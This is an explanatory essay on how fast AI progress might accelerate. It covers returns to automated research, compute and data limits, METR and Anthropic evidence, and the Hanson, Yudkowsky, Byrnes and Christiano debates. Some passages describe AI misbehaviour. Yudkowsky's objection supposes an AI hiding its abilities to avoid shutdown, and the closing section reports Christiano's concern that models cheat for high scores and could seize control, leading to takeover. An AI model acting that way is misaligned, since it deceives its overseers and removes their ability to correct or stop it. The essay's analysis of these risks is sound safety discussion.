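Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1, even though AI researchers keep multiplying. Each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last if *r* is 1.2, and 1.19 times as long if *r* is 0.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

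| Returns to software research (*r*) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 9,000 years |

The highest and lowest values come from Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought. In 2025 they gave a central estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which is wide enough to allow almost any outcome.

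The range for *r* is wide partly because *r* depends on how much software has improved in the past, which researchers dispute. As a made-up example, suppose that cumulative research effort on language models grew 1,000-fold, or about ten doublings, over the decade before 2023. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain is about 14.4 doublings of efficiency, which would make *r* 1.4. Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold gain would make it 1.2. But Gundlach and colleagues also calculated that the same innovations might have produced only about a 20-fold gain in a small training run, which would make *r* 0.4. The choice between published estimates can therefore move *r* from above 1 to below it.

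The model also makes strong assumptions:

- AI does all the research, and the amount of compute stays fixed.
- Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles research effort.
- The value of *r* doesn't change as easy improvements run out.
- Research never has to wait, for example for a training run that takes months.

The third assumption must eventually fail. With *r* fixed at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, efficiency would become infinite after about four and a half years. Even if progress accelerates at first, it has to slow down as software approaches whatever limit exists.

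### Limits from compute and data

AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to carry out experiments. If a company adds more of these systems without adding chips, each one gets fewer experiments, so doubling their number may not double the research effort.

To allow for this, suppose that doubling research labour multiplies total effort by only 2^*a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1. The time ratio becomes 2^(1/*r* − *a*), so progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1/*a*. If *a* is 0.5, *r* would have to exceed 2. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last.

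Nobody knows how well labour can replace compute. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this from the spending of four AI companies. The two substituted easily in one version of their analysis but hardly at all in another, which took into account that experiments must grow along with the largest models.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings rule out the most pessimistic views about compute, because Anthropic has apparently doubled its pace by adding research labour and compute hasn't stopped it so far. He still finds it plausible that compute will become the bottleneck a little later. His view on compute changed only slightly, and much less than his view on how soon AI will fully automate research. Many readers merged these two conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full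 recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Even if it arrives that soon, the returns to further research might be too low for progress to keep accelerating.

If much of the past gain from better algorithms depended on training runs getting larger, the same research would achieve less with a fixed supply of chips. Forethought has raised this problem, and METR's findings don't resolve it because Anthropic's training compute kept growing, though no faster than before. Nobody has yet observed the feedback loop at constant compute.

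Forethought also discusses data as a possible bottleneck. AI can help produce better data by filtering text, writing synthetic problems and building environments in which a computer checks the answers. It has more trouble supplying examples for tasks where checking an answer requires an expert or a long wait. If progress on such tasks depends on people, large numbers of automated researchers would mostly improve the skills that are easy to check.

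METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic improvements would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

### Friction, weak feedback and rejected papers

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in March 2026 that friction in complex organisations would absorb much of the benefit of automation. A company has to choose between projects, combine their results and divide its chips among them, and these tasks can get harder as the number of projects rises. Anthropic's experience partly supports him. Besides the delay in reviewing code, the company reports far more new ideas and tools than its staff can pursue.

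METR's estimate answers part of this objection because it covers the company's models rather than individual tasks. Any friction within Anthropic has already slowed the progress the index records. The gap between the 12x some staff report and the 2x METR estimates could be due partly to friction and partly to exaggeration. But even if a company has doubled its pace despite friction, doubling it again may be much harder.

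Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made a stronger objection in September 2026. He argued that the feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. In the simple model, if *r* were 0.2, a fifth of the threshold, each doubling of efficiency would take 16 times as long as the last, so the loop would fade almost at once.

METR's later finding that research has sped up doesn't refute Naam. A company can get a large one-time benefit by handing its coding to AI, even if the resulting improvements do little to speed up later research. Testing Naam's claim would require measuring how much each of several generations of models speeds up work on the next. For this reason, Davidson divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, labour increases total research effort, and effort produces better AI. He thinks recent evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first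 stage but is less informative about the other two.

There is also evidence that AI agents still can't reliably choose what to investigate, interpret the results and turn them into a worthwhile study. In "shadow evaluations", agents wrote papers on projects that human researchers had carried out, and those researchers rejected the agents' papers.

Agents do much better when they have a number to improve. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents studied how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while the agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

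The two results are consistent. Anthropic's argument relies mainly on work like the second experiment, so rejected papers don't undermine it unless choosing problems is what limits progress.

### How large are the improvements AI systems find?

Most of the published improvements found by AI systems are small. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores every version automatically and builds on the best. It found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It also made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

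In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent work for about two days on nanochat, a small language-model project he had already tuned by hand. The program, which he called autoresearch, tried around 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, those 20 or so changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a speed-up of 1.12x, or about 0.6% per change. The automated system that took the nanoGPT speedrun record in June improved it by just under 3%.

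Anthropic's 52x speed-up is far larger, but its starting code left a lot of room for improvement. Cutting three percent off a record that expert contestants have been lowering for two years may be the greater achievement. Anthropic warns against treating the 52x figure as a speed-up in real training.

Small gains can still be worth a great deal if they take little effort to find. Twenty improvements of 0.6% every two days would double efficiency in less than two weeks. No known project has kept up anything close to that rate, because each change an agent finds leaves fewer to find and some gains overlap. The number of improvements therefore matters at least as much as their size, and how quickly they run out matters more than either.

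AI has also produced at least one very large algorithmic idea, OpenAI's strongly polynomial method for linear programs, though its practical value is still unknown.

### Does automation favour small improvements over new architectures?

Today's methods probably favor small changes. An agent that runs hundreds of short experiments can quickly detect a change that makes training 1% faster. A new architecture is much harder to judge this way. As in the speedrun, an untuned replacement usually loses to a well-tuned component, and a short run with a small model can't reveal an advantage that appears only at large scale. AI architectures also have no equivalent of a mathematical proof, which shows that an idea works however little it resembles earlier ideas.

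Cheap experiments could reduce this bias. Escaping a local peak means testing changes in combination, and there are usually too many combinations for people to try. At the rate Karpathy's agent runs experiments, testing every pair of changes in a system with 100 parts would take two weeks. Testing every group of three would take about 15 months, or a few days with a hundred agents and the chips to run them. Agents could also spend a few days tuning each new design before comparing it with the old one. Large-scale tests would remain expensive, so companies would still have to choose which designs to test at that scale.

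If AI mainly speeds up small improvements, its effect on overall progress depends on whether those improvements can continue without new architectures. Suppose that, without automation, small improvements and large innovations each account for half of the progress over ten years, and AI then makes the small improvements arrive ten times as fast. If the two kinds are independent, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast. If they must alternate, with five years to find a new architecture and five to refine it, automation cuts the cycle from ten years to five and a half, and progress is only about 1.8 times as fast.

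Hollander and Mokyr expected something like the second case in industry, and Anthropic allows for it in AI. In one of its three scenarios, progress stalls until someone finds an architecture to replace the transformer, though Anthropic considers this unlikely. In the scenario it considers most likely, people still set the direction while AI does most of the other work. METR did not find strong diminishing returns, which suggests that small improvements won't run out within a year. If they do eventually run out, automation will make that happen sooner.

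## Should the pattern seen in other systems be expected to hold for advanced AI?

Robin Hanson's case for gradual AI progress extends a pattern from other systems to AI. It runs roughly as follows:

1. In technology, business and nature, most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations.
2. Intelligence is similar. A mind is a collection of many tools, and most of its ability comes from the more specialised ones.
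3. So AI will improve mainly through many small innovations.
4. So people will have plenty of warning before human-level AI arrives, and many developers will share in the progress.

The evidence for the first claim depends on how one counts. Small improvements produced much of the progress in oil refining, but most of the total value of patents comes from a minority of them.

Hanson bases the second claim on what people, companies and nations find useful. He told AI Impacts that most of the value of what people learn at school and at work comes from many specific skills, and relatively little from the most general ones. He suspects that people who expect a few great insights are picturing someone as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann, and assuming he was better at about five basic things rather than at a hundred thousand small ones.

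But the third claim doesn't follow from the second. Even if a mind needs thousands of specialised tools, a single innovation in how it learns could supply many of them. The same basic architecture and training method let language models translate, write code and answer legal questions, though nobody designed a separate module for each. Hanson may be right that a trained model contains many specialised tools but wrong about how developers got them there.

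### Why Yudkowsky expected AI to be different

Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that the historical pattern comes from a world in which people improved their technology while their brains stayed much the same. Once AI systems design better AI systems, the innovators improve too, so he thought past growth was a poor guide to AI progress.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his argument that this feedback should either fade out or explode, because steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. The simple feedback model also switches between these outcomes at *r* = 1, but when *r* is close to 1, progress speeds up or slows down over years rather than weeks.

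According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of their predictions, Yudkowsky also thought that only about ten insights were missing, and that there might be only one or two. He expected an AI that had them to pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours.

In 2017 Yudkowsky presented AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view. As he understood Hanson, the time an AI would need to recreate accumulated human knowledge would prevent sudden gains. Yet AlphaGo Zero surpassed earlier programs within days without using any of that knowledge. Yudkowsky also stressed that it did so without redesigning itself. He thought other labs couldn't simply copy it because DeepMind had special chips, special expertise or both.

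Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow tools improving quickly without much human knowledge, and that one large advance barely changes the overall distribution. To see when the second point holds, suppose that advances as big as AlphaGo Zero come in one year out of ten if Hanson is right, and in one year out of three if AI is unusually lumpy. The table shows how likely different ten-year records are under each view.

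| Years with a large advance, out of ten | Probability if Hanson is right | Probability if AI is unusually lumpy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 9% |
| 2 | 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 6% | 26% |

A single large advance in ten years would favour Hanson by more than four to one, because Yudkowsky's view predicts more. Two would favour neither side, and three would favour Yudkowsky. The rates behind these results are made up, but they show that weighing AlphaGo Zero as evidence also requires counting the years without a comparable advance. Hanson told AI Impacts that DeepMind's progress in Go was a real lump, about as large as others in the previous 70 years of computing.

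DeepMind's lead in Go was also short. It published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, and by May 2018 Facebook had released an open-source program, based on DeepMind's methods, that won all its games against top professionals.

Later systems relied more on human knowledge. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II began by imitating human players, and language models learn from a large part of everything people have written. According to the 2023 review, this is slight evidence for Hanson's view if language models are a better guide to general intelligence than AlphaGo Zero. They now clearly are, although the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models is somewhat closer to AlphaGo Zero's training.

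### Hanson's citation test

In 2018 Hanson proposed a test that doesn't depend on single cases. He argued that if AI research is unusually lumpy, a few AI papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations. He expected citations to be distributed among recent machine-learning papers much as they are in other fields, but he didn't check this himself.

Many fields seem to have about the same inequality in citations. In 2008 Filippo Radicchi and colleagues divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. The resulting distributions were nearly the same across very different fields, and close to lognormal. A lognormal distribution with the spread they estimated would give the most cited 10% of papers about 44% of the citations and the top 1% about 12%. A 2012 reanalysis by Ludo Waltman and colleagues found quite a few exceptions, especially in engineering and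 the social sciences.

The test works only if citations reflect the size of an advance, and Hanson conceded that they might reflect its rank instead. Suppose the three best results in one field improve performance by 10%, 8% and 6%, and those in another improve it by 1,000%, 50% and 2%. If researchers in both fields cite the best result most, the second-best less and so on, the two fields could have identical citation curves. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence that fields differ in lumpiness before accepting it.

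Citation counts may not reflect the size of advances. Papers attract citations partly because they already have many, which could produce similar citation curves in every field regardless of how large the advances are. Within AI, citations also match measured gains poorly. The paper that introduced the Adam optimiser has roughly as many citations as the one that introduced the transformer, well over 100,000 each, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from a later version of Adam was tiny compared with the transformer's. Adam is popular partly because researchers can use it with almost any neural network.

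Hanson suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant. Returns were much more concentrated in some of Scherer and Harhoff's samples than in others. The samples don't all measure the same kind of thing, but they provide no evidence that lumpiness is the same everywhere. The similarity of citation curves is therefore very little evidence about AI.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden change

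Steven Byrnes expects the present pattern of AI progress to end when researchers discover a different kind of algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack. His main evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building it fit into a rather small genome, and the cortex repeats much the same circuit about 100 million times. That one design let people invent farming, science and computers without evolving a new part for each.

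Byrnes makes several unusually specific guesses about what will happen once someone finds this algorithm:

- Training it to human level will take about a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022.
- Going from the first impressive version to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) will take 0 to 30 person-years of research.
- That step will take two years at most, and a single training run might cover all of it.

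People would get almost no warning in this scenario, because the new kind of AI would look useless next to language models until it was nearly finished. Whoever built it first could end up far ahead of everyone else. Unlike Yudkowsky in 2008, Byrnes doesn't think the sudden change depends on AI improving itself.

He finds some support, which he calls weak, in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that better learning algorithms have added fairly little since the transformer. He infers that researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after finding a new approach. If so, the next approach would need few small improvements that could slow it down.

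Critics object that a weaker version should come first. The new algorithm would probably be inefficient at first, but developers could make up for that with more computing power. Byrnes estimates that the finished algorithm might need roughly 10²² FLOP. A company with 10²⁶ FLOP could then get similar results from a version 10,000 times less efficient, long before anyone could train the finished one on a gaming computer. The brain also had to evolve step by step, which suggests that many of its parts are useful without the rest.

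Byrnes replies that a version without some essential part wouldn't do anything that language models can't already do, so few people would notice it. He asks critics to name an obstacle that would let an AI become impressive but then hold it back for hundreds of person-years. Poor efficiency could be such an obstacle, but how long it would last depends on the details of an algorithm nobody has found yet.

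Another objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable idea. Byrnes points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize. An AI-assisted proof followed in November 2026. The long wait fits his claim that important ideas can stay hidden for a long time, but AI's recent success in mathematics counts against his expectation that language models would remain ordinary research tools. If language models help to find the new algorithm, its discovery could be part of a gradual speed-up in research.

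### Christiano's case for continuous but fast change

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots from human feedback, has defended a different kind of gradualism from Hanson's. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself. He therefore expected someone to build AI slightly below human level before anyone builds human-level AI.

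According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" scenario would be far faster than anything in modern history. Christiano still gave a faster change about a one-in-three chance.

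His view relies heavily on competition. If a simple change could make an AI product ten times better, companies working hard to improve it have probably already found that change. This is why he thinks human evolution is a poor guide to AI. Evolution wasn't selecting our ancestors for their ability to do science, so a modest change to the brain could unlock a lot of unused ability. But AI companies are trying to improve useful abilities directly.

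How much competition smooths progress depends on what the competitors are working on. Thousands of people are trying to improve language models, but far fewer are working on the kind of algorithm Byrnes has in mind. Even a field with many researchers can miss something outside its usual approach.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that progress can follow a smooth curve and still surprise people. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper when its IQ rises from 5 to 15, but society changes completely when it rises from 66 to 200. World output might not provide a warning either, because governments can delay products such as self-driving cars, and an AI that expected people to shut it down might hide its abilities.

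Christiano's own recent forecasts make the output test look less useful. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), he sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. World output is still growing only about 3% a year. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output soon doubled within a year, the four-year doubling would never have happened. AI itself could still have improved gradually, with the economy lagging behind.

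### How the forecasts have done

In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He didn't trust the forecasts of 40 or 50 years that researchers often gave, partly because the same people gave much later dates when asked when most workers would lose their jobs. He put more weight on what experienced researchers said about how far their own specialities had come in 20 years. He also saw little difference between the AI boom at the time and earlier ones.

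A century, or until 2119, now looks far too long for the remaining progress. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports Christiano's figures for a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. AI systems completed fewer than 2% of the jobs acceptably in late 2025 and around 40% a year later, so they still fail most of them. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also argued that the surge of AI-driven mathematics in October 2026 surpassed the whole previous decade.

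Hanson's forecast assumed that the future would resemble the past in both the pace of progress and the size of the steps. He was wrong about the pace, but he could still be right about the size of the steps, because progress can speed up without the steps getting larger. Suppose human-level AI requires 1,000 small improvements of equal size. If researchers make ten a year, they will need a century. If they start at ten a year but double their rate every two years, they will need only about ten years.

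The 2023 review covers more of the debate. It considers only predictions that later events had tested, and concludes that Hanson did a little better overall. The table summarises its main verdicts.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, lead to AI? | It was promising | No | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Probably not | Yes | Yudkowsky, so far |
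| Could AI projects easily use each other's advances? | Yes, as designs converge | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Did progress depend heavily on compute? | Yes | Much less than on algorithms | Hanson |
| How many insights would AI need? | Thousands, mostly small | About ten, or fewer | Leans towards Hanson |

Readers disputed some of these verdicts. One argued that language models can't exchange knowledge directly and that developers mostly train new models from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But AI projects share more than this reader suggested. A model can learn from another model's outputs, and developers can combine models that started from the same base by averaging their parameters. Improvements to the transformer also spread easily between projects, including ones that work with images or speech.

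Yudkowsky's estimate of the compute needed is harder to judge than the verdict suggests. He guessed that a mind about as clever as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Today's models need vastly more compute, but this shows only what current methods require, and someone could still discover a much more efficient one, as Byrnes expects. Even so, anyone who relied on Yudkowsky's view in 2008 would have been badly surprised by how much companies later spent on computing power.

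Another reader thought Yudkowsky had so far been more accurate about how soon AI would arrive and how general its architecture would be, while Hanson had been more accurate about the importance of compute, large investments and companies that sell AI to the whole world.

The number of insights is the hardest to score. The review leans towards Hanson partly because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the transformer was one simple idea, and that later models mostly added computing power and engineering. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates support Yudkowsky's defenders on the transformer's importance, but leave out reasoning models and better data.

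But the transformer didn't have the effects that Yudkowsky expected from a great insight. Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI used it in a language model the following year. Much of its advantage appeared only as developers spent far more on compute. The transformer is evidence for Yudkowsky's view that a few innovations produce much of the gain, but also for Hanson's view that progress spreads between developers.

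### What small steps imply

Even if AI continues to improve in small steps, most of Hanson's other conclusions need further assumptions. How fast AI improves depends on how quickly the steps come. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but much too steep to ski down safely. It describes a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

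Small steps make some warning more likely, because weaker systems come before stronger ones. Whether people can use the warning depends on how long the stronger systems take to arrive, whether anyone measures the right abilities, and whether the public sees the results. In a single year, AI went from failing nearly all of the freelance jobs to completing two-fifths of them. Infobae reports Christiano's complaint that companies hold the most important information. A sudden jump can also come with plenty of warning, as the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic did.

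When progress comes in small steps, any one discovery gives a developer only a small lead, but a company can still build a larger one by making many discoveries and keeping them secret. So far, such secrets haven't lasted long. Even reasoning training, a large innovation, gave OpenAI only a few months' lead over DeepSeek. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best closed models on average. The best open models were still some months behind in late 2026. Comparing released models may understate the leading companies' advantage, since those companies have stronger models they haven't released.

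A lead of a few months would matter much more if progress sped up, even if each individual improvement were still small. At Anson Ho's best guess of a tenfold improvement in software efficiency each year, a three-month lead means software about 1.8 times as efficient. If AI automated enough research to fit ten years of progress into one, a possibility that Christiano takes seriously, the same lead would mean software more than 300 times as efficient. The lead might shrink if rivals copied or stole the new models, and Christiano doubts that the companies could stop a determined government from stealing them.

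The size of the steps doesn't determine the value of compute either. The transformer was a large innovation that made compute more valuable, because its advantage grew with scale. The algorithm Byrnes expects would also be a large innovation, but it would make compute much less important. Small improvements can also make compute more or less valuable.

This difference matters for policy because a government can track AI development by monitoring large data centres only if advanced AI requires them. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and organisations could eventually train a superintelligent AI.

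### Expecting gradual change and a high risk

In November 2026 Christiano gave three public lectures that combined his gradualist view with a severe warning. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) quotes him as saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world, and no person or government can stop them. He would put the chance at about even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects the actual risk to be lower, because they won't take the very fastest path, but still exceptionally high.

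None of this requires a single great discovery. Christiano expects AI to take over more and more of AI research, so that improvements come faster and faster. He also thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores and sometimes cheat to get them. He fears the same tendency could lead more capable models to seize control of whatever determines their scores. According to BetaKit, he thinks progress must eventually slow, but sees no evidence that it will in the next four years.

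Infobae reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. By November he described the risk over the next year as closer to 10% than 1%. He also put the chance that AI progress will keep accelerating at about two-thirds, up from 50%, though with low confidence. He said he had become more worried mainly because of AI's results in mathematics and computer science and METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

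Many of the steps between faster research and a takeover are uncertain. thezvi, who largely shares Christiano's concern, points out that an AI might get its reward and then not care about further control, or that people might notice the problem while they could still fix it. Christiano acknowledges that his biggest forecasting error was expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did. He also says that we can't use similar past events to determine whether the chance of a takeover is 10% or 50%, and that any number is a personal judgement.
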